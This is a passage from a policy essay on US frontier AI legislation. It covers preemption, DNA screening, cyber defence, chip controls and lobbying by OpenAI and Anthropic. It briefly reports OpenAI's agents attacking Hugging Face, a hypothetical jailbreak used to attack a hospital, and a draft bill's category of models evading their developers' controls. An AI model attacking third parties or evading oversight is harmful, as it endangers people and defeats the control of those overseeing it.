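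Lehane said OpenAI had been especially successful in California and New York by working through the governors. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that has clashed with OpenAI, told Politico that the company had worked to weaken both states' laws. But he was pleasantly surprised that it supported Illinois's bill, which requires outside audits, because he had expected it to push for a version without them. OpenAI's support for that bill suggests that its campaign has aims other than getting the weakest possible law.

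In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the matching laws should require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warned states against adding much else, especially against conducting highly technical reviews or making national security decisions. He also called many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft "thoughtful and worthy of support."

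The more this campaign succeeds, the less companies lose without preemption, because complying with three nearly identical laws is only a little harder than complying with one. The main benefit of preemption to OpenAI would then be that no state could later impose stricter requirements.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic starts from nearly the opposite position. It says Congress should displace state law only by enacting a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and that states should otherwise keep their full authority. Rozen (2026) reported the proposal on June 10 in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Anthropic said that any preemption should be "surgical," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

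Even a strong federal law would replace state rules only on functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts would resolve ambiguities in favor of the states and could not find implied preemption.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | White House | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law required first | A comprehensive framework based on the three state laws | One at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | A "minimally burdensome" standard with no new regulator | Disclosure, incident-report and audit rules in the same bill |
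| State laws displaced | Those on "the same frontier safety risks" | Only those on functions Congress expressly takes over | Most AI-specific laws, including those on development | Those "specifically regulating" development, for three years |
| Left to the states | Other areas, such as youth protection, energy and AI education | Everything else | General laws, zoning and the state's own use of AI | General laws and rules on deployed systems |
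| Lawsuits over harm | Accountability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor | State claims preserved, and compliance gives no immunity | No penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct | Probably preserved under general law |

Anthropic's framework offers Congress several options for blocking dangerous models, so people could disagree about which federal laws are strong enough to meet the company's first condition. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably not meet it because, as Bullock points out, it is unclear what CAISI could do if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The condition also measures federal law against one company's proposal, and Congress could reasonably choose a different standard. Anthropic's limits on the scope of preemption are more useful because legislators could copy them into almost any bill.

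### The cost of differing rules

Supporters of preemption argue that complying with differing state laws takes money that companies could spend on better products or safety. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* cites Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who signed a broad AI law and then asked Congress to preempt state laws like it. Colorado has since replaced that law with a lighter one.

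Counting bills exaggerates the patchwork of state AI laws, because most of the laws have little to do with training frontier models. Every state introduced AI legislation in 2025 and 38 enacted some, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). But Fu and Phillips-Robins found that 22 states passed laws in 2024 against AI-generated sexual imagery of children or people who had not consented, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Only Colorado imposed extensive duties on developers.

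Their article appeared before California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier laws, which use the same thresholds and impose similar duties. A company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest version. The burden of differing rules is therefore a weak argument for replacing state frontier safety laws today. The argument would be much stronger if states required incompatible tests, or if a dozen of them each insisted on evaluating every model. Carmakers accepted separate California emissions rules but asked for national standards when other states began to write their own.

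### National security expertise

Lehane argues that only the federal government has the experts and classified systems to evaluate the most dangerous AI capabilities. Bullock agrees that it has far more capacity than any state. Bullock fears, for example, that auditors under Illinois's law will compete to be the least demanding, because the law requires them to follow generally accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write them.

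This is a convincing argument for federal testing, but not for taking away states' other powers. A state does not need classified information to require a company to publish its safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Congress could assign classified testing to federal agencies and leave states free to regulate disclosure. Fu and Phillips-Robins found the same division of work in the regulation of many earlier technologies.

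### States as the only working regulators

Defenders of state law point out that Congress has repeatedly failed to act. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, wants Congress to set strong minimum protections and let states exceed them. States can also respond sooner than Congress if a minimum proves too low.

Bullock worries that a federal law with broad preemption could freeze 2026's rules in place, because Congress might take years to update them. The history of AI legislation supports him, since three states enacted frontier safety laws in less than a year and Congress has enacted none. A federal minimum avoids this problem, but it lets a single large state set stricter rules that affect the whole country. That seems acceptable while state laws mostly require disclosure and audits, but it would be harder to justify if one state could stop a model's release nationwide.

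### What happens if preemption comes first

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that under OpenAI's plan, state laws would be gone years before the federal system worked. Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests, hire staff and certify assessors.

OpenAI's blueprint calls for preemption with a federal framework "in place." That could mean a framework that works or one that Congress has enacted, and a statute would have to specify which. Khan also warns that "the same frontier safety risks" needs a precise definition, or companies and states will spend years in court arguing over the line between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection.

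The danger is smaller for disclosure, because Congress could write the duty to publish a safety framework into a statute, and companies already publish such documents. The danger is larger for audits and government testing, which depend on standards and staff that do not exist yet. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, large developers would have a year after enactment to hire a licensed auditor, but CAISI would have to license auditors first.

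Under federal railroad law, states may regulate safety until the federal government issues a rule covering the same subject. An AI law could work the same way. Illinois's audit requirement would lapse only when federal audits had begun, and New York's reporting deadline only when CAISI was ready to receive reports. Companies would face two sets of rules for a while, but they would have a good reason to help CAISI get started quickly.

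### A lawsuit after an AI-assisted attack

Suppose that in 2027 a criminal gets around a frontier model's safeguards and uses it to shut down a California hospital's network, and two patients die. The developer had known about the jailbreak for a month and had not fixed it, which violated its own published safety framework. The patients' families sue for negligence, a claim that judges developed under the common law. California's attorney general sues under S.B. 53 because the company did not follow its framework.

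With no federal law, both cases can go ahead. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The families would have to prove that a reasonable company would have fixed the jailbreak and that the fix would have prevented the deaths. The developer would argue that the criminal was responsible, and might win.

Under the White House framework, the attorney general's case would end, because S.B. 53 regulates AI development. The developer would argue that the families' case must end too, since damages would penalize it for someone else's crime. The families would reply that negligence law applies to everyone and that the framework leaves general laws in place. The framework's wording supports both arguments, so the result would depend on how Congress wrote the statute.

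The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also block the claim under S.B. 53 for three years, although state attorneys general could seek injunctions under the new federal rules. The families' claim would probably survive because it rests on general law.

OpenAI's plan would displace the S.B. 53 claim, but it is less clear whether the families could sue. The blueprint preserves accountability for severe harms and rejects "blanket" safe harbors, which suggests that they could. A clinic that lost $200,000 in a similar attack might have more trouble, because its loss might not count as severe. Khan notes that liability usually depends on whether a company was careless, and that the blueprint does not say whether following federal rules would be a defense.

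The exact words of the statute could decide the families' case. The Congressional Research Service explains that when Congress displaces state "requirements," courts normally include common-law duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. But when a boat safety law displaced any state "law or regulation," the Supreme Court held that the phrase did not include those duties. Even a clause preserving lawsuits may not protect a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag because it conflicted with the aims of the federal safety standard, even though the federal statute said that compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

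Anthropic's proposal gives the families the most protection. It expressly preserves common-law claims, and its ban on implied preemption would rule out the argument that succeeded in *Geier*. The developer could still tell the jury that it had followed federal rules, but that would not create a presumption in its favor. The S.B. 53 claim would probably fail if Congress had taken over the rules on safety frameworks. The attorney general could still sue under general consumer protection law if the company had misled customers about its safeguards.

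## Laws aimed at misuse outside the AI companies

Rules for a few developers have little effect on someone who uses a foreign open-weight model, or no AI at all. So the company leaders also support laws covering the suppliers attackers need, the organizations they target and the people who do the harm. The second part of Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers such measures, and OpenAI's blueprint has a shorter list.

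### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers submit online, then ship it to them. Vaccine researchers depend on this service, but someone could also use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. An AI model can supply instructions but not the DNA, so the synthesis company is a good place for a check.

The White House issued a national screening policy on November 5, 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. Two guides explain it: the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An order goes through these steps:

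1. The supplier sends any order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, to a screening service that NIST has verified.
2. The screener looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. The supplier verifies the customer's identity.
4. If the screener finds a match, it reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier looks into the customer's reasons.
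5. If the supplier cannot resolve the concern, it reports that too and should refuse the order. It keeps the records for at least eight years.

Human judgment matters because many matches are innocent. Legitimate laboratories study dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share some of those viruses' genes. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes an early federal protocol that flagged only the closest match in a database, while the industry's own consortium had a person assess the whole list of matches.

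The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in a laboratory. Except during limited offline use, a new machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized.

Determined people could still get around the checks. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that they could split an order among several suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many synthesizers already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it.

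A bigger weakness is that the policy binds only recipients of federal life sciences funding. They must buy from approved suppliers or risk losing the money and being barred from federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can buy from anyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy helps against terrorism mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers.

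A later president could also withdraw the policy. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how Biden's administration turned voluntary guidance into a funding requirement in 2023 and Trump revoked it by order in 2025, leaving suppliers unsure what would come next.

### The screening bills and their supporters

A statute could cover every supplier and would be harder to undo. S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in January.

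To catch orders divided among companies, the bill would let suppliers submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and looks for pieces of the same sequence at different companies. Auditors would place test orders at random to see whether suppliers caught them. A court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

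A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The House sent the Senate a milder bill in July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*. The House Science Committee's summary of that bill describes NIST research and a public-private consortium to inform standards, neither of which would require anyone to screen orders.

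AI company leaders have been unusually united on this issue. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter in June, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In the letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces, they asked Congress to pass a law during the current session making screening and recordkeeping mandatory. With records, investigators could trace an attack to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious.

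The letter praised "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill, so a signature is not an endorsement of S. 3741. When that bill was introduced, Senator Cotton's office listed supporters including the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, but no AI developer. OpenAI has endorsed a state bill, California's AB 1864, which Lehane backed in September after the legislature had passed it. The bill would make suppliers and synthesizer manufacturers follow federal screening standards, regardless of who their customers are.

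Suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, since those that screen orders now compete with those that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the policy's challenges. The random tests in S. 3741 are a useful protection because a supplier would have to catch dangerous orders, not just show that it had bought approved software. Hopkins also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which would close part of the international gap without a treaty.

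### Disease surveillance and protective stockpiles

If screening fails, early detection can limit the damage, but a test designed for natural viruses might miss an engineered one. Anthropic wants government to build "pathogen-agnostic" surveillance, which can detect unfamiliar organisms as well as those on a list. For example, a laboratory might sequence all the genetic material in a city's wastewater and look for anything spreading unusually fast.

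Anthropic also recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers, who would have to keep power, water and hospitals running before a vaccine was ready. It proposes cleaner air in public buildings, more research on drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, and regards screening as only one of many tools.

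These measures would help against a natural pandemic too, so they are worth funding even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon. But they take years to build, and Congress tends to lose interest between outbreaks. Anthropic gives no budget or order of priority. Respirators are probably the best early purchase, because they work against any airborne disease and need no new science.

### Handling 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports

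Anthropic's most specific cyber target is for handling reports of software flaws. It asks Congress to fund the national cybersecurity agency and related bodies to handle 10 to 100 times the current number of reports, each in less than seven days. That agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

For each report, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge its severity, find the people who maintain the software and coordinate a repair before attackers learn about it. Suppose an office receives 100 reports a week and spends four weeks on each, so it has about 400 open at any time. If each report took one week instead, the office would have 1,000 open at ten times the volume and 10,000 at 100 times the volume. The backlog grows less than the volume because each report takes less time, but the office would still have to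 finish between 1,000 and 10,000 reports every week instead of 100.

Hiring alone could not achieve this, so the agency would have to automate much of the checking. Anthropic also does not specify whether the seven days end when the agency passes on a confirmed report or when a patch is ready. Passing on a report within a week seems achievable, but finishing a patch is much harder, since maintainers already needed two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. Congress should therefore fund maintainers as well as CISA, or faster reporting will only move the backlog from the agency to the maintainers.

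A patch protects only the organizations that install it. Anthropic wants binding patching schedules for operators of critical infrastructure, adjusted to each sector because a power plant can't restart its control computers whenever a new patch arrives. It also wants manufacturers to publish the date when they will stop supporting a product, and a public program to replace equipment that can no longer get updates. Replacement is expensive. When the government paid rural telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, Congress initially provided $1.9 billion for a job that cost nearly $5 billion.

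### Help for small utilities

Many water utilities, school districts and rural hospitals have no security staff to meet such a schedule. Anthropic proposes sending them engineers, paying for outside security services and setting up regional centers that monitor many small organizations at once. The engineers would begin by listing every device, installing patches promptly and disconnecting industrial controls from the internet. A utility could use a data diode, which lets readings out of a control system but no commands in. Anthropic also proposes stockpiling hard-to-replace grid and water equipment, so that a destructive attack would not leave a town waiting months for parts.

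This may be the most useful cyber proposal in the framework. The attackers that British officials described in November relied on old weaknesses, so patching and monitoring networks would stop many of them. Small operators are the least able to pay for that work.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on giving defenders better AI. Its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) supports modernizing old government systems and widening "trusted access" to AI-powered security tools. Those tools could help a small utility, but only if somebody there has time to act on the results.

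### Legal protection for sharing threat information

An attacker banned by one AI company can open an account with another. Anthropic and OpenAI both want the law to make it safer for developers to warn each other. Anthropic's proposal covers jailbreaks, methods of vetting customers and intelligence about attackers, and a separate provision covers biological and other weapons threats. Anthropic asks for exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. OpenAI asks more generally for "legal certainty."

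The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies that share technical signs of an attack. But Congress wrote it before chatbots, and it does not clearly cover a jailbreak or a suspicious conversation about virology. It also lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily.

A broader, permanent law would cost little and would probably help catch some repeat offenders. It should cover only information about threats, because companies that agreed on how to vet customers could also agree on whom to refuse. It should also limit what companies share about innocent users. Anthropic wants to encourage companies to keep data for a short time so that analysts can trace misuse, which would mean keeping some private conversations that a company might otherwise delete.

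### Chip export controls

Export controls target hostile governments. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. In his June essay, Amodei argues that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are a major reason for the American lead over China, and that democracies should tighten them together. He compares a country whose rival is three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He calls two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step." OVERWATCH would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales.

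OpenAI agrees that the government should strengthen the controls and close loopholes. It argues that leading in computing would improve safety by giving the United States the capacity to evaluate and govern frontier systems.

In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure. He said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in four years. He would rather developers everywhere, including in China, build on American technology. Trump has partly accepted this view. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

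Both sides may be right over different periods. A shortage of chips can slow Chinese developers now and give them a reason to build a domestic industry that later makes the controls useless. The next two or three years matter most for misuse, which favors Amodei's position. But his military comparison depends on an American lead of years, and Chinese models trail by months.

The effect of chip controls on ordinary attackers is also indirect. The controls may delay the next powerful Chinese open-weight model and give defenders more time to prepare, but they do nothing about models that criminals have already downloaded.

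### Action against distillation

Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) weakens chip controls because it lets a developer copy some abilities with much less computing power. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation can lead to misuse because the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

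Anthropic's framework calls for channels through which developers can report distillation campaigns, and their own countermeasures, to a federal agency and to one another. It would also require covered developers to monitor for these campaigns. OpenAI's blueprint calls for tighter export controls but does not mention distillation.

A broad ban on distillation would be a mistake, because companies also routinely distill models, including their own, to make smaller and cheaper ones. A company also cannot easily tell a customer who is collecting training data from one who asks many questions. Fake accounts and evasion of regional limits are easier to define and prove, so a law should focus on those. Sharing reports is a sensible start, though it also helps American developers protect their products from cheaper competitors.

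### Sexual deepfakes, digital replicas and child safety

Congress has gone furthest against the publication of intimate images without consent, a kind of misuse that the frontier AI companies' proposals mostly leave out. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes this a federal crime, even when the images are realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

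The law applies no matter which model made the picture, but enforcing it depends on finding the offender, and it punishes publishing the picture rather than making it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could use false requests to get lawful material removed, since platforms have little time to check them.

The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. They could sue those who distribute unauthorized copies and those who make products designed mainly to produce them. A general-purpose model would usually not count as such a product.

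Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. OpenAI endorsed the NO FAKES Act in 2024, and Google's YouTube endorsed it in 2025. OpenAI's 2026 agenda names neither measure, but it supports criminal penalties for distributing sexual deepfakes and protection against unauthorized replicas, with exceptions for parody and journalism. Anthropic's framework does not address either problem.

OpenAI wants criminal law to clearly cover AI-generated and altered child abuse imagery, and to clarify liability for people who deliberately produce or solicit it. It also supports making reports to the CyberTipline, the national system through which online companies alert investigators, more useful. Better reports could matter as much as new offenses, because a vague report takes up investigators' time without helping them find a child.

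OpenAI also backed California's SB 1119, which would require companies that offer companion chatbots to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and provide parental controls. OpenAI's support for laws aimed outside the AI companies therefore does not amount to a general attempt to avoid regulation.

### Who would pay

Most of the other costs would fall outside the AI companies. DNA suppliers would pay for screening and pass some of the cost on to laboratories. Utilities would have to patch their systems faster, platforms would have to review complaints, and Nvidia would have to give up sales. Taxpayers would fund the respirators, the surveillance and CISA's expansion.

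This division is often efficient. A DNA supplier can stop a dangerous order much more cheaply than a chatbot company can detect every customer who might place one. The biological measures also protect against dangers that AI companies did not create. The case for making taxpayers cover all the cyber costs is weaker, because Anthropic itself says that frontier models are speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities beyond what the present system can absorb. AI companies could also profit, since some of the public money for automated patching would be spent on their models.

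Amodei accepts in his essay that AI companies should absorb the electricity price increases caused by data centers, and he suggests taxing "relevant companies" to support workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic's framework contains no similar principle for cyber defense. Congress could charge covered developers a fee based on their AI revenue and spend it on software maintainers and small utilities. There is some precedent for this, since New York and Illinois already make large developers help pay to administer their frontier AI laws.

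## How the companies press their case in Washington

AI companies and their founders put more money into the 2026 elections than into federal lobbying. In February 2026 Anthropic gave one political group $20 million, more than six times what it had spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025. Some of the most direct ways to influence Congress cost much less, such as a chief executive meeting senators in private or a company's staff writing text for a bill.

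### Federal lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies to report their spending every quarter. The latest year with complete figures is 2025, because the last report for 2026 is not due until January 20, 2027. The amounts below are approximate.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24 million | $26 million |
| Google | More than $10 million | More than $10 million |
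| Nvidia | $0.6 million | Nearly $5 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $3 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, and Nvidia's grew even faster. Meta still spent over four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, competition and children's safety, and Nvidia has a large stake in export controls on chips. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much each company spent lobbying on frontier AI rules.

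In its lobbying filings, a company reports one spending total for all issues, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, and which chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted. It does not have to name the officials it met or say what it asked them to do, so two companies on opposite sides of preemption could file nearly identical reports.

Federal filings also leave out state lobbying, which both OpenAI and Anthropic treat as a major part of their work. The Chinese financial news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (华尔街见闻, 2026) covers a December 7 social media post in which Amodei described Anthropic's efforts. After California passed S.B. 53, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Amodei also believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law. He wrote that for every op-ed he published, he did many similar things behind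 the scenes that took as much of his time.

Federal law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who flies to Washington for a few days of meetings spends far less time than that, so the company does not have to list them as a lobbyist.

### Meetings with lawmakers

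Altman went to Washington in June 2026 and argued for government testing without mandatory approval. He returned on July 29, shortly after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) gathered several news organizations' accounts of the second trip. Altman told reporters that he "certainly" supported legislation on AI and cybersecurity but had not discussed specific proposals with the lawmakers. He thought the government should be able to test frontier models with new levels of capability, but did not commit to making the tests mandatory.

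Altman had also come to discuss OpenAI's next model. When reporters asked whether and when the company would release it, he answered, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about." Officials had controlled access to GPT-5.6 only a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI needed the goodwill of the government whose rules it was trying to influence. Altman also planned to see Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that week. Federal agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary review of new models, so OpenAI had a chance to comment on the design. There is no public evidence that Altman's visit changed it.

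By September the Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks on an AI bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the resulting bill might let the industry police itself. Five days before that report, Lehane had urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. His deadline favored whichever bill was closest to ready, and the committee's was an obvious candidate. OpenAI could sincerely want a law and still prefer a bill that the skeptics considered weak.

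Amodei was also due to meet privately with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee in February 2026 to discuss AI policy, Rabello (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*. The committee oversees export controls, which Amodei wants Congress to tighten. Unlike a hearing, a closed meeting leaves no public transcript, so voters can't compare what an executive tells senators with what he says publicly.

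Companies also hire people who already know officials. Anthropic recruited Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, another former Biden official. It also hired policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Such hires can backfire when a new administration takes office. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported in 2025 that Trump officials had complained about the Biden hires at a White House meeting and come to see the company as an obstacle.

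### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

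Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model.

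The draft was narrower than the framework Anthropic had published in June. The framework would let an agency act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the draft required an imminent one. The draft's list of dangers also omitted automated AI research, one of the framework's four risks. Anthropic took the casualty and damage figures from California law, where they help determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose. In the draft, they would determine when the government could stop a model.

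Safety advocates, usually Anthropic's allies, reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act (the Obernolte–Trahan bill) and arguably made dangerous models legally harder to stop than under existing law. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. By October 20, the company had promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

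Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, so the company wrote one and sent it to a small number of offices. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, such as Amodei's September ideas about slowing development, which were too new for the company to have put into legal language.

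Cimino promised to revise the preemption clause so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He wanted a court to apply a meaningful standard to blocking because officials could abuse the power, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used."

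Cimino compared the court procedure with emergency action against workplace hazards. Mowshowitz objected that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to block a model first and argue in court afterward. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

His most persuasive objection concerns bargaining. When an organization circulates a bill, legislators take it as a request and usually expect to grant somewhat less. If the company best known for wanting strict rules opens with a weak draft, senators who want stricter rules have a harder time presenting them as reasonable. Anthropic explained that the text was only a translation, but the offices that received it had no reason to treat it as anything but the company's position.

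### Amodei's explanation

Amodei did not give his own account until December 7, when he replied to Charlie Bullock of LawAI in a post of more than 2,200 words. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that people now had to judge the company by its actions.

Anthropic's CEO confirmed that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language. He took responsibility for his staff having packaged the language as a complete document, which made it easy to mistake for a finished bill once it leaked, and for their having written the preemption clause too broadly. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

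He also admitted that he had never read the draft. He said it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress.

This fits Cimino's statement better than it fits Anthropic's first response. In October a company spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," which suggests the company wanted the bill passed. Neither of the two mistakes Amodei singled out concerns the standard for blocking a model, which was one of the critics' main complaints. His explanation may be entirely true about his own involvement, but it does not show that the offices understood the draft to be unofficial.

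Amodei had worked on legislation much more closely in 2024. He thought California's S.B. 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. So he wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor and drafted most of Anthropic's letter requesting amendments. He also called the governor. Legislators made many of the changes, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

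The December post drew almost 1.9 million views and many hostile replies, including one asking why the head of a private company should be designing American laws. Outside groups of every kind routinely draft text for Congress, whose offices have small staffs and few technical experts. Secrecy is a bigger problem than the drafting itself, because disclosure law does not require a company to publish text it gives to a congressional office, and the public saw this draft only because somebody leaked it. Requiring companies to publish such drafts would let opponents answer them early and would impose almost no burden.

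### The wording shared with Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, sets six minimum conditions for a federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The sixth, on preemption, closely follows the limits in Anthropic's June framework, including the ban on implied preemption and the rule that courts resolve ambiguities in favor of the states. Many advocates of state authority would agree with those limits, but the two texts also use the same examples and legal phrases, which makes the resemblance striking.

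Anthropic published first, with a proposal that Rozen dates to June 10, 2026. ARI's undated statement probably appeared in late July or early August. In it, ARI mentions the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's models and says all three leading developers had published blueprints, the last of which, Hassabis's, appeared in July. ARI also promises a detailed plan within days, and it issued that plan in early August.

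The order of publication does not establish who wrote the language. The people Amodei thanks for comments on drafts of the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework include Brad Carson, ARI's co-founder and president and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The public evidence is consistent with ARI copying the published framework, someone at ARI suggesting the language to Anthropic beforehand, or both using an older text.

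Carson, ARI's president, also leads Public First Action, the political group that received Anthropic's $20 million in February and depends heavily on Anthropic's money. He runs it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Public First Action and ARI are separate organizations, so the gift does not show that Anthropic paid for ARI's policy work.

ARI's August plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, disagrees with Anthropic on several of the most important questions, which suggests that the company does not control ARI's positions. Under the plan, the government would set minimum safety standards, and its own examiners would check every covered developer from the start. In an emergency, officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Anthropic's draft would have required them to go to court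 first.

The August plan replaces the shared approach to preemption with one in which a company that met a federal rule would automatically satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, but only if the federal rule was at least as protective. States could always set stricter rules. ARI also accuses all three leading developers of retreating from or working around their own safety commitments.

The overlap is good evidence that the two organizations shared language, and the acknowledgment shows that they were in contact, but neither shows that Anthropic directed ARI. Even so, a senator who receives the same clause from a company and an advocacy group should not count them as two independent opinions.

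Carson's public advocacy raises a similar problem. In a September op-ed in Fortune, *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026), he cited warnings by Amodei and Altman and urged Congress to act. He asked for mandatory incident reports and guaranteed access for auditors, who would work with government examiners. These requests are reasonable and go beyond the companies' voluntary promises. But the author's note identified him only by his position at ARI, and readers deserved to know that he also led a group funded by Amodei's company.

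### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the election money went through super PACs. These committees can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals to support or attack candidates, as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. They must disclose their donors, but some work alongside nonprofits that usually don't have to.

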